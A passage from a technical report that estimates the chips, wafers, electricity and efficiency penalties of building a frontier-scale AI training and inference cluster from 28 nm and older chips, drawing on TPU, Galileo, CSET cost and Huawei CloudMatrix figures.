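| Arithmetic compared | 8-bit integer | 16-bit floating-point | 32-bit, against the H100's 16-bit |
| Dies per H100e | 21.5 | 43 | about 350 |
| Dies for the reference cluster | 24 million | 47 million | 390 million |
| Wafers, accelerators only | 190,000 | 1 million | 7 million |
| IT power with servers | 5.2 GW | 22 GW | 89 GW |
| Racks at 11 kW | 470,000 | 2 million | 8.1 million |

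If Colossus 2 trained a model in 8-bit arithmetic, every total in the middle column would double, because the TPU v2 has no faster 8-bit mode.

Using an energy factor of 1.4 instead of 2 lowers the IT power to 15 GW, and using 3.7 raises it to 41 GW. Both figures apply the factor to the full 460 W, although part of that goes to memory and the host server, whose efficiency doesn't depend on how the accelerator is made.

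The arithmetic needs little of this power. By Dally's figures for 45 nm, a grid of 16,384 units running at 700 MHz would use about 23 W and occupy about 95 mm², and both figures would be lower at 28 nm. Most of the 460 W and most of the die therefore go to storing, moving and coordinating data, where a better design could save a good deal.

Google's next chip, the TPU v3, is also a 16 nm chip. It reaches 123 trillion operations per second at a design power of 660 W, 2.7 times the throughput of the TPU v2 for 1.4 times the power. Its die is at most 700 mm². Assuming the same halving of throughput at 28 nm, matching the reference cluster would take about 18 million chips, 470,000 wafers and 12 GW. The training-chip case is closer to what a competent first attempt would need than to the best the process allows.

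### Khan and Mann's cost model

In a 2020 CSET study, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann approached the same problem through cost. They imagined a 5 nm graphics processor the size of the P100, with 90.7 billion transistors, and estimated the cost of building and running a chip with the same specification on processes back to 90 nm. An older process needs more silicon for the same number of transistors, so fewer chips fit on each wafer. At 16/12 nm, for example, CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* lists $3,984 per wafer and $331 per chip, which implies 12 chips per wafer, compared with 71.4 at 5 nm.

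| Process | Production cost per chip | Electricity per chip per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $3,877 | $9,667 | $32,900 |
| 65 nm | $2,298 | $7,733 | $25,500 |
| 28 nm | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 |
| 16/12 nm | $577 | $622 | $2,440 |
| 7 nm | $421 | $242 | $1,150 |
| 5 nm | $426 | $194 | $1,010 |

The first two cost columns are from Khan and Mann, and the third adds three years of electricity to the production cost. The production cost includes the foundry's price, design, packaging and testing. The "chip" is hypothetical at the older nodes. At 90 nm it would cost more than a whole wafer, so a real designer would have to divide it among several dies.

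The study's best-known result is that leading-node AI chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones. Buteau, in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, warns against treating this figure as a constant, because it depends on the reference chip, its utilization and the price of electricity. The ratio also depends on which older process is compared with 5 nm. In the table, it is 33 for 90 nm but only 7.6 for 28 nm.

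Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticised Khan and Mann's production costs, which assume that depreciation and profit take the same share of the price at every node. TSMC writes off equipment over five years, so the equipment on its 90 nm lines had been written off long before. Jones, whose company sells a rival cost model, concluded that the wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. Such errors hardly affect the result for old chips, because electricity makes up most of their cost. Doubling the production cost at 28 nm would raise the three-year total by only 10%.

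The energy estimates are more doubtful. In Khan and Mann's model, a 28 nm chip uses almost ten times as much electricity as a 7 nm chip with the same specification. Google's engineers found that arithmetic takes at most 4.3 times as much energy at 45 nm as at 7 nm, which is a wider range. Manufacturers usually advertise the power saved at a fixed speed, and multiplying several such claims together could exaggerate the total saving. Google's figures deserve more weight because they come from people who design chips on these processes, so the energy penalty for 28 nm is probably smaller than Khan and Mann's model implies.

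HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives estimates close to CSET's, at $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014 and $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer. But a finished AI accelerator now sells for far more than the few hundred dollars in the 2020 model. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

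Khan and Mann's point that energy dominates the cost of old chips still holds, but for a modern cluster the purchase price now outweighs the electricity. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Colossus 2 would use just under $1 billion of electricity a year if it ran constantly at full power, compared with a capital cost of $35.8 billion. At 28 nm, a million wafers at $3,000 each would cost about $3 billion, while running at 30 GW would cost about $21 billion a year in electricity.

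### Processes older than 28 nm

Two rough assumptions extend the training-chip case to 45, 65 and 90 nm. The first is that the number of circuits that fit on a die is inversely proportional to the square of the node label, which matched physical dimensions better on these processes than it does today. The second is that energy per operation rises at least in proportion to the label, as it would if the voltage stayed the same. The upper power figures for 65 and 90 nm use Khan and Mann's energy costs instead.

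| Process | Chips | Wafers | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 47 million | 1.0 million | 22 GW |
| 45 nm | 120 million | 2.6 million | 35 GW |
| 65 nm | 250 million | 5.5 million | 51 to 73 GW |
| 90 nm | 490 million | 11 million | 70 to 91 GW |

These chips have the same die size, yield and clock as the 28 nm version. The clock is realistic, since Intel sold 90 nm processors that ran at more than 3 billion cycles per second. The die size is less realistic, because a 90 nm die would have room for only a tenth of the 28 nm grid, and much of the remaining space would go to circuits that every chip needs.

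Epoch AI compared the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers in late 2025, tens of gigawatts, to the peak electricity demand of New York State. A 28 nm cluster matching Colossus 2 would be on that scale by itself, at 30 GW with cooling. A 65 nm cluster would need 71 to 102 GW, and a 90 nm cluster 98 to 127 GW. Training a frontier model on a cluster of that size is already hard to take seriously with 45 nm chips and absurd with 65 nm chips.

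Even so, the 90 nm training chip would need about as much power as the K80, a 28 nm chip. Designing a chip for its workload can therefore make up for using a manufacturing process about three generations older.

### The argument that 12 nm is enough

*Defying Moore* argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could match Nvidia's 5 nm H100, and it tries to separate the benefit of a newer process from that of a better design.

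To measure the benefit of the process, the article divides a model's running time into three parts. In some operations the chip is waiting for data from memory, in some it is limited by arithmetic, and in the rest it is held up by delays that neither more bandwidth nor more arithmetic would remove. The overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

The r terms are the shares of time limited by memory bandwidth, computation and latency, and they add up to 1. The s terms are the speedups for each kind of operation. The article sets s_bw to 1 because an old chip can use the same memory as a new one. For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, it assumes 6.7 times as many arithmetic units running 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. It tries several values for the latency speedup, including the square root of the gain in area, about 2.6.

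For language models the article uses shares of 26% for memory, 64% for computation and 10% for latency:

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The move from 12 nm to 3 nm thus makes the chip at most 2.9 times as fast, although its arithmetic throughput is 14.5 times as high. The corresponding gains are 2.0 at 7 nm and 2.6 at 5 nm. By the usual reading of Moore's law, three generations should give a factor of 8. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would give a gain of less than 4, because the chip would still spend the same time waiting for memory.

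*Defying Moore* tests the formula on two real Nvidia chips, the 12 nm V100 and the 7 nm A100. For BERT, an early language model, the formula predicts a speedup of 2.3 times on the A100, and the measured speedup is 2.1. The largest error is for a recommendation model, with a predicted speedup of 1.8 times and a measured one of 1.2. The formula overestimates the newer chip's advantage in nearly every test, so these errors don't favour the article's conclusion.

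The choice of time shares is a bigger weakness. The formula needs shares of time on the old chip, but according to the article, the 64% was calculated for a hypothetical 3 nm chip. If arithmetic takes 64% of the time on a chip that does it much faster, it must take nearly all the time on the old one, and the gain from the new process would be close to 10. The article's measurements of BERT on the V100 offer a better test. Computation takes 72% of the time, memory 25% and latency 3%, which gives a gain of 3.2. The conclusion therefore holds for BERT, but it doesn't set an upper limit for all language models. With 90% of the time in computation and 10% in memory, the gain would be 6.2.

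The article simulates a chip called Galileo to measure how much better design helps. Galileo has many small tiles, each with a simple processor core, a unit for matrix and vector arithmetic and a share of the on-chip memory. A tile that holds data pushes it to the tiles that will need it, so they don't have to request it. Galileo lacks the large register files and 64-bit arithmetic of an Nvidia GPU. The simulation replays lists of operations recorded from real AI programs and estimates the time and energy each would take.

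A smaller version of Galileo has about the same peak throughput as the A100 but a die of 498 mm², compared with the A100's 840. In the simulation it trains models 2.2 times as fast on average and runs them 2.5 times as fast. The larger version is the one that competes with the H100:

| | Galileo, 12 nm (simulated) | H100, 5 nm (350 W version) |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| Peak 16-bit throughput | 590 trillion per second | 756 trillion per second |
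| Design power | 350 W | 350 W |
| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Average training speed, relative | 1.1 | 1 |
| Average inference speed, relative | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training work per unit of energy, relative | 3.0 | 1 |

Galileo outperforms the H100 on average despite its lower peak performance because the simulation predicts that it would use a larger share of that peak. But the averages cover image, speech and recommendation models as well as language models. Galileo trains BERT, the test closest to a modern language model, more slowly than the H100 does. The article attributes this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also adopt.

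The efficiency result is also uncertain. Both chips have a design power of 350 W and train at nearly the same speed, so Galileo could be three times as efficient only if it drew far less than 350 W in practice. Nobody has built the chip, so its actual power draw hasn't been measured. The real V100, which has a similar die on a 12 nm process, peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a fifth of Galileo's figure. Designers have learned a lot since Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, but a simulation is limited evidence for a fivefold improvement at the same node.

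The simulated chip also uses four stacks of HBM2e, a fast memory that only a few companies make and that someone limited to old factories might not have. The article considers one chip at a time and doesn't cover connecting thousands of them. The H100 in the article is a slower version than the one used to define the H100e measure, and Nvidia has since released chips more than twice as fast as either.

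12 nm is not a mature node either. Moving Galileo to 28 nm would reduce its density by a factor of about 2.3 (1.16 to reach 16 nm, then 2 to reach 28 nm) and raise its energy per operation by a factor of about 2.6 (1.29, then 2). Its 2.4 GHz clock speed would probably have to fall as well. If it halved, each chip would peak at about 127 trillion operations per second, and the reference cluster would take about 8.6 million chips and 320,000 wafers. The chips alone would need 1.7 GW. Doubling that to include the rest of the server hardware, as in Nvidia's H100 systems, gives 3.3 GW.

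That is less than a sixth of the 22 GW in the training-chip case, and it is the most optimistic total here for training at 28 nm. A capable design team might achieve part of that reduction. The TPU-based figure is safer for planning because it is based on a chip that Google built and used to train models.

### One design at seven nodes

Ganti and Xu, of the chip start-up XgenSilicon, studied designs from 3 nm to 28 nm. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search for the best chip for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a separate search at each node to choose the number of cores, the memory for each core and the division of work between cores. This is a fairer comparison than shrinking a fixed layout, because the best layout for an old process may be quite different.

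| | 3 nm | 7 nm | 14 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 1,722 | 1,122 | 462 | 132 |
| Clock, million cycles per second | 1,000 | 570 | 400 | 250 |
| Silicon area | 648 mm² | 1,220 mm² | 1,992 mm² | 3,545 mm² |
| Text produced, tokens per second | 29,809 | 11,115 | 3,264 | 623 |
| Power | 51 W | 46 W | 14 W | 3.8 W |
| Operations per unit of energy, 28 nm = 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |

The 28 nm design produces 1/48 as many tokens (words or fragments of words) per second as the 3 nm design and uses 5.5 times the silicon area, so it would need more than 260 times the area for the same output. It uses only 3.5 times the energy per token. If real chips followed this pattern, using an older process would increase the number of wafers needed far more than the electricity.

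The area penalty is probably an overestimate, though. Ganti and Xu cap the 28 nm clock at 250 MHz, about a third of what the first TPU achieved at 28 nm. Much of the silicon is also read-only memory that permanently stores the model's 15 GB of parameters. Such a chip can't train a model or switch to a new one, and at 28 nm it is several times too large to make as a single die.

Ganti and Xu's power figures are too low to use directly. They imply that the arithmetic for one 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 0.32 picojoules at 28 nm. Dally's figure is 2.0 picojoules at 45 nm, and even a full 4.3-fold improvement would only reduce that to about 0.47 picojoules at 7 nm. The 28 nm arithmetic would therefore be more efficient than real 7 nm arithmetic. Ganti and Xu acknowledge that all their results are analytical estimates that nobody has yet tested in silicon.

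Comparisons between nodes are less vulnerable to such errors, because a mistake that affects every node equally cancels out. They still make the old processes look slightly better than they are. The 28 nm chip has few cores and uses only 6.5% of its power for communication between them, while the 3 nm chip uses a third. Counting only the power used for arithmetic, the 3 nm design is 5.5 times as efficient as the 28 nm one, and the 14 nm design is 1.7 times as efficient. The 1.7 figure is fairly close to the factor of 2 in the training-chip case, and using it there would lower the power estimate from 22 GW to about 18 GW.

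## What memory, networks and failures take away

The totals so far compare peak rates, which no real cluster sustains. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a test at Meta that trained one large model on 98,000 H100s. Each GPU sustained about 450 trillion operations per second, or 45% of its 16-bit peak. If a 28 nm cluster also ran at 45% of its peak, the earlier totals would stand. If it ran at less, it would need more chips, by this factor:

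multiplier = utilization of the modern cluster ÷ utilization of the 28 nm cluster

Slow memory raises the multiplier mainly for inference, while networks and failures raise it mainly for training. Totals without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### Memory and inference

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers:

throughput = peak throughput or (memory bandwidth × operations per byte), whichever is smaller

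The first TPU reads a model's weights at 34 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so to stay busy it has to use each byte in about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) and needs only about 300 steps per byte in 8-bit arithmetic, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024).

Few of Google's applications used each weight anywhere near 1,350 times. Jouppi and colleagues measured six applications, which represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference, and found that memory bandwidth limited four of them. Those four ran at 2.8 to 12.3 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 92 trillion. One of the other two, a convolutional network, reached 86 trillion. Such networks apply the same weights at many positions in their input, and this one used each weight nearly 2,900 times. The average for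 all six was 21.4 trillion, or 23% of the peak, but about 12% when weighted by how much Google used each type of network.

A faster clock would have barely sped up the four memory-limited applications, so the smaller cluster that a 50% faster TPU seemed to allow would be too small for most of Google's work.

Language models make heavy demands on memory too. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In "prefill", the chips process the whole prompt at once, so they use each weight many times and arithmetic is often the limit. In "decode", they produce the answer one token at a time and must read the weights repeatedly, so memory is the limit. Models that reason at length before answering spend more of their time in decode.

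If memory bandwidth alone determines the speed, the comparison with the H100 becomes:

3,350 GB/s ÷ 34 GB/s = about 98 TPUs per H100

98 × 220 W = 22 kW per H100

22 kW × 1.1 million = 24 GW

That is 4.6 times the 5.2 GW in the integer case. The cluster would need about 108 million TPUs and 850,000 wafers. The newer chips in Colossus 2 hardly change the comparison, because their bandwidth per H100e is about the same as the H100's. They have more than twice the H100's throughput, and Ma and Patterson's figures for the chips' memory stacks imply up to about 2.5 times its bandwidth.

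Batching can reduce the penalty. If a chip works on many requests together, it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. The H100 reaches its peak at about 300 requests, after which larger batches help only the TPU:

| Requests in a batch | TPUs per H100 | IT power for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 300 | 98 | 24 GW |
| 600 | about 49 | 12 GW |
| 1,350 or more | 21.5 | 5.2 GW |

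The lower rows are optimistic. Each request also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far, which the chip has to read for every new token. Requests with different text can't share this data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the cache can be as large as the model itself, and a TPU has only 8 GB of memory in total. Large batches also take longer to gather and process. Google's developers set a 7-millisecond limit on response time for one application, which kept the TPU to 80% of its maximum throughput and the K80 to 37%.

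Slow memory also delays each answer. A TPU takes about a quarter of a second to read its full 8 GB, while an H100 reads its 80 GB in 0.024 seconds. Suppose a model has a trillion 8-bit weights and uses all of them for every token. If its layers were spread over about 120 TPUs that worked in turn, each token would take about half a minute, compared with 0.3 seconds on H100s. An operator with no deadline could accept that delay, but matching the H100s' speed would require splitting each layer across many more TPUs, which would exchange small messages constantly. Ma and Patterson point out that network delay matters more than bandwidth for such messages.

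Better memory removes most of these problems without a newer logic process. The K80 is also a 28 nm chip, but its graphics memory supplies 160 GB/s to each die. About 21 TPUs with the same memory would match an H100's bandwidth (3,350 ÷ 160), almost the same number as are needed to match its peak arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues modelled this design and found it would run Google's mix of applications 3.9 times as fast, or 3.2 times after allowing for communication with the host server. A four-TPU server's design power would rise only from 861 W to about 900 W, so the whole cluster would need about 5.3 GW. The 4.6-fold penalty therefore comes from the TPU's memory.

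Ordinary server memory might do as well. By Ma and Patterson's figures, three DDR5 modules would supply 153 GB/s for about 36 W, if someone could build a 28 nm chip able to drive them. Supply could still limit how much memory of any kind a builder could get.

Keeping all the weights on the chips would avoid external memory, but each TPU has only 28 MiB of on-chip memory, so one copy of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need about 34,000 TPUs. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried this approach with much larger on-chip memories. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew those memories, and both companies had to add external memory.

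The K80 compares much better with the H100 when memory is the limit. With 8-bit weights and batches of fewer than about nine requests, 21 K80 dies could match an H100, whereas matching its peak arithmetic would take 350. The cluster would then need about 5.3 GW instead of 89 GW. But few operators would run H100s with such small batches, because most of the chips' arithmetic units would sit idle.

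### Splitting one training run

Training processes many tokens together, as prefill does, so memory bandwidth is a smaller problem. Dividing one job among tens of millions of chips is the harder problem.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then combine their proposed changes to the model, called gradients. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, each group has to receive about two numbers per model parameter after each batch.

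Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across chips, so the chips must combine their partial results at every layer. This requires far more communication than the other methods do.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. The chips exchange little data, but the later ones have nothing to do until the first results reach them. In a simple pipeline, the wasted share of time is:

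idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

The operator divides the batch into pieces. With eight stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time if there are eight pieces and 18% if there are 32. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they still need about twice as many pieces as stages.

Data and pipeline parallelism both work better with bigger batches. But above a "critical batch size", the gradient is already accurate enough that more data per step barely improves it. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model, had 63 million tokens, or 1.3 tokens for each of the 47 million chips in the training-chip case. Data parallelism alone can't keep that many chips busy, so thousands of them would have to share each copy of the model and communicate at every layer.

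Splitting the work among more chips also increases the total communication. A chip's share of a matrix multiplication can be pictured as a block, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and communication proportional to its surface area. If 43 old chips replace one H100 and divide its block evenly in all three dimensions, each does 1/43 of the H100's arithmetic but about 1/12 of its communication. The H100's network link carries about 400 gigabits per second in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, so each old chip would need about 33 gigabits per second. The whole cluster would need 3.5 times the network capacity of a modern cluster.

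If the old chips' links were only 1/43 as fast as the H100's, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips once bandwidth is the limit. Using 43 times as many chips would cut utilization by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5.

In 2024, they used their model to estimate that H100s would start to lose utilization in three-month training runs of more than about 10^28 operations. At 45% utilization, the reference cluster could perform about 4×10^27 operations in three months, or about 40% of that limit. If the links slow down in proportion to the chips, the limit falls with the square of chip speed, so it would be about 5×10^24 operations for chips 43 times slower.

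The square arises because the number of chips that can efficiently share a model is proportional to the model's size. Slower chips do less work in three months, so the developer has to train a smaller model, on which fewer chips can work efficiently. By the same formulas, a model suited to a run of 4×10^27 operations could be trained on about a million chips before efficiency fell, whatever the chips' speed, but the training-chip case has 47 million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that these limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, since small changes in the inputs have large effects.

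Latency, the delay before a message arrives, is a less immediate problem. The model allows 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. For a run the size of the reference cluster's, that delay could grow about 25-fold before it reduced utilization. It would certainly grow somewhat. In Meta's network, messages take 7 times as long between racks in the same zone as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings. The training-chip case fills 2 million racks, so the operator would have to keep the chips that share a layer close together.

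Fast links within groups of chips could avoid much of the bandwidth penalty. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat an eight-GPU server as one large processor because its internal links are much faster than those outside. At 11 kW per rack, two racks would hold about 48 of the training chips, slightly more than one H100's worth. If fast links joined the chips in each pair of racks, the network outside would carry about as much traffic as a modern cluster's.

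### Training across several sites

A 22 GW cluster would probably have to occupy several sites, whether or not that helped to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* worked out how a company could spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites along a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site would process its part of the batch for about five seconds, then exchange gradients with the others in less than a quarter of a second. Even if no communication overlapped with computation, training would take only 5% longer.

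The links between sites would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Old chips don't make the exchange between sites harder, because the amount of data exchanged depends on the model and not on how many chips each site uses.

Nobody has reported a run on that scale, but smaller ones have worked. Meta's 98,000 GPUs were in four buildings, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings close together. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

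Training over the ordinary internet is much harder. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training DeepSeek v3 would take about 5,000 years if sites exchanged gradients after every batch, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers avoid this delay by compressing what they send and by using methods such as DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes.

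These methods are somewhat less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, so the same result takes 1.5 times as much computation. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, it would take 6 times as much.

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and called it the largest collaborative run of this kind so far. The training took about 5×10^23 operations (6 × parameters × tokens), 1/8,000 of what the reference cluster could do in three months. In July, *Agora* (2026) reported an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained over 40 days by 330 volunteer machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The run was 63%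 as efficient as a centralized H100 cluster, so at that small scale, training over even very poor connections took only about 1.6 times the computing power.

### Failures

Ordinary training is synchronous, meaning the chips take each step together. A single failure therefore stops the run until it restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Three sets of measurements show how often this happens in large clusters.

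In a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per GPU every 83,000 hours, or 9.5 years. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and high-bandwidth memory was the most common single cause. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a similar range of 80,000 to 100,000 hours for typical GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which is about twice the rate. Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes, a still higher rate per GPU.

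The table applies these rates to larger clusters. The 24 million chips are the integer case and the 47 million are the training-chip case:

| Measured cluster | Hours between failures, per chip | 1.1 million chips | 24 million chips | 47 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | every 4.6 minutes | every 13 seconds | every 6 seconds |
| 504 B200s | 39,000 | every 2.1 minutes | every 6 seconds | every 3 seconds |
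| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | every 1.6 minutes | every 4.5 seconds | every 2.3 seconds |

Meta's training steps took about 20 seconds. At that length, a synchronous run on 47 million 28 nm chips would average three to nine failures per step, so it would almost never complete one. Restarting 100,000 GPUs after a failure took up to 10 minutes.

The failure rate of a 28 nm chip could differ from these. A simple chip without high-bandwidth memory would avoid the most common fault in Meta's list, but worn or improvised hardware might fail more often. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation in failure rates even within a single cluster of A100s. Better chips alone wouldn't solve the problem, because each would have to be 470 times as reliable as Meta's for 47 million of them to fail no more often than Meta's 100,000.

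*MCCL* (2026) describes network components that slow down without failing and stay slow for thousands of steps, making every other chip wait. Slow components are harder to find than dead chips, and a cluster of this size would always have some.

To reduce the time lost to failures, Meta divided its cluster into 12 groups, each with a copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue after a shorter pause. In the 98,000-GPU test, this reduced the time the whole cluster was stopped from 10 minutes to 3. Assuming a failure every 18 minutes, Salpekar and colleagues calculated that the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. A three-minute pause is still far too long for a cluster that has a failure every few seconds.

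Google researchers have gone further. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group, or "learner", trains at its own pace and sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and doesn't wait for the rest. The researchers simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, with each chip failing about once a year:

| Share of the cluster's time spent on useful work | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
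|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops for each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner that can continue without the failed part | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 16 independent learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The paper's rule of thumb is that a cluster with 16 learners keeps the same share of its time useful as a single learner with a sixteenth of the chips. At Meta's two failure rates, 47 million chips would fail as often as 5 million to 14 million simulated chips. The cluster would then need about 33 to 92 learners to keep 88% of its time useful.

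More learners may make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that training with DiLoCo across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the trend continued, 33 to 92 learners would need 2.0 to 2.4 times as much. The newer method looks better. With eight learners and simulated failures, a 5-billion-parameter model scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. But the researchers used thousands of real chips, not millions, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters.

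Old chips also need spares ready to replace failures. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* reports that if 0.1% of GPUs are out of service and 64 of them must all work together, about 94% of such groups are complete. Replacing those 64 GPUs would take about 2,750 of the training chips, and with the same share out of service, only 6% of these larger groups would be complete. But each group would lack only about three chips on average, so a 1% reserve would nearly always be enough if the network could switch the spares in automatically.

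Failures barely reduce inference output because each copy of a model runs separately. Even if a copy used 1,300 TPUs, it would fail about once every 64 hours at the lower of Meta's rates. A ten-minute restart after each failure would take up less than 0.3% of its time.

### The range for inference and training

| | Inference, integer case | Training, training-chip case |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 to 4.6 | about 1 |
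| Network | about 1 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Failures | about 1 | about 1.1 |
| Combined multiplier | 1 to 4.6 | 1.1 to 4 |
| IT power at equal peak throughput | 5.2 GW | 22 GW |
| IT power with the multiplier | 5.2 to 24 GW | 24 to 88 GW |
| Wafers with the multiplier | 190,000 to 850,000 | 1.1 million to 4 million |

For inference, the multiplier depends almost entirely on memory. A builder with graphics memory like the K80's could expect a multiplier close to 1, while one using the original TPU could expect a multiplier near 4.6 for most text generation.

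The training range is less certain because it depends on fault tolerance working on far more chips than anyone has tried. It doesn't multiply the network penalty by the possible 2.4-fold penalty for using many learners, because independent learners exchange much less data, so a builder would largely face one penalty or the other. A builder who wired the chips well and split the run into learners might stay below 2, while one who relied on slow links would be near 4. Without fault tolerance, a builder couldn't train a model on the whole cluster at all.

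Developers also use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and separate machines can do it with little communication. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the model for INTELLECT-2, which volunteers helped to train over the internet. For that kind of training, fast memory would matter more than a fast network.

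## What working clusters on older processes show

Huawei already makes up for weaker chips by using more chips and more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips made on a 7 nm process. The system has about 1.6 times the peak throughput of a rack of Nvidia's newer chips but uses 2.5 times the energy per operation. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, compared with 0.86 kW at Colossus 2. Both Huawei examples use a process node between 28 nm and the leading edge, so they are only indirect evidence about 28 nm. Totals without a named source are this report's own calculations.

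No known cluster on the scale of Colossus 2 runs on 28 nm chips. Such a cluster would need 3.3 GW of IT power even under the most optimistic training estimate, which is based on moving the simulated Galileo chip to 28 nm. The largest site in Epoch AI's ranking has about 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The missing sites are more likely to be small than large.

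### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's Ascend 910C is a package of two identical dies that share eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 910C's peak as 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about three-quarters of an H100's. The 910C's memory bandwidth is 3.2 TB/s, nearly the same as the H100's.

Each server in the system, called a node, holds eight of these chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold the 48 nodes, and four more racks hold only switches. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's own description, the central switches that join the nodes form seven separate groups of 16, and each of a node's seven switch chips connects to every switch in one group. That makes 448 switch chips in total (48 × 7 + 7 × 16), more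 than the system's 384 accelerators.

The links leaving a node have as much total capacity as the links inside it, so a chip can send data to another node almost as fast as to a chip in its own. By Huawei's figures, bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node, and messages take less than a microsecond longer. Tensor parallelism, which usually has to stay inside one server, can therefore spread across many. A separate network connects one CloudMatrix to another.

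Fast links between racks need optical fibre. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, counted 6,912 optical transceivers in Huawei's cluster, or 18 per accelerator. Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

The natural comparison is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 linked B200 chips. Tom's Hardware puts the CloudMatrix's peak power at 559 kW. Patel and colleagues give 4.1 times the NVL72's power and 2.5 times its power per operation, from which the right-hand column follows:

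| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 300×10^15 | about 180×10^15 |
| Peak power | 559 kW | about 136 kW |
| Energy per 16-bit operation | 1.9 picojoules | about 0.75 picojoules |
| Power per H100e | 1.8 kW | about 0.74 kW |

The sources disagree about how much of this power the accelerators use. Tom's Hardware gives 350 W per 910C, and Blablová and Rahman give 700 W. The higher figure is more plausible, because at 350 W a 7 nm chip would be about as efficient as Nvidia's B200. At 700 W, the 384 accelerators would draw 269 kW, slightly less than half the total. The rest would go to the ordinary processors, the network and other server hardware.

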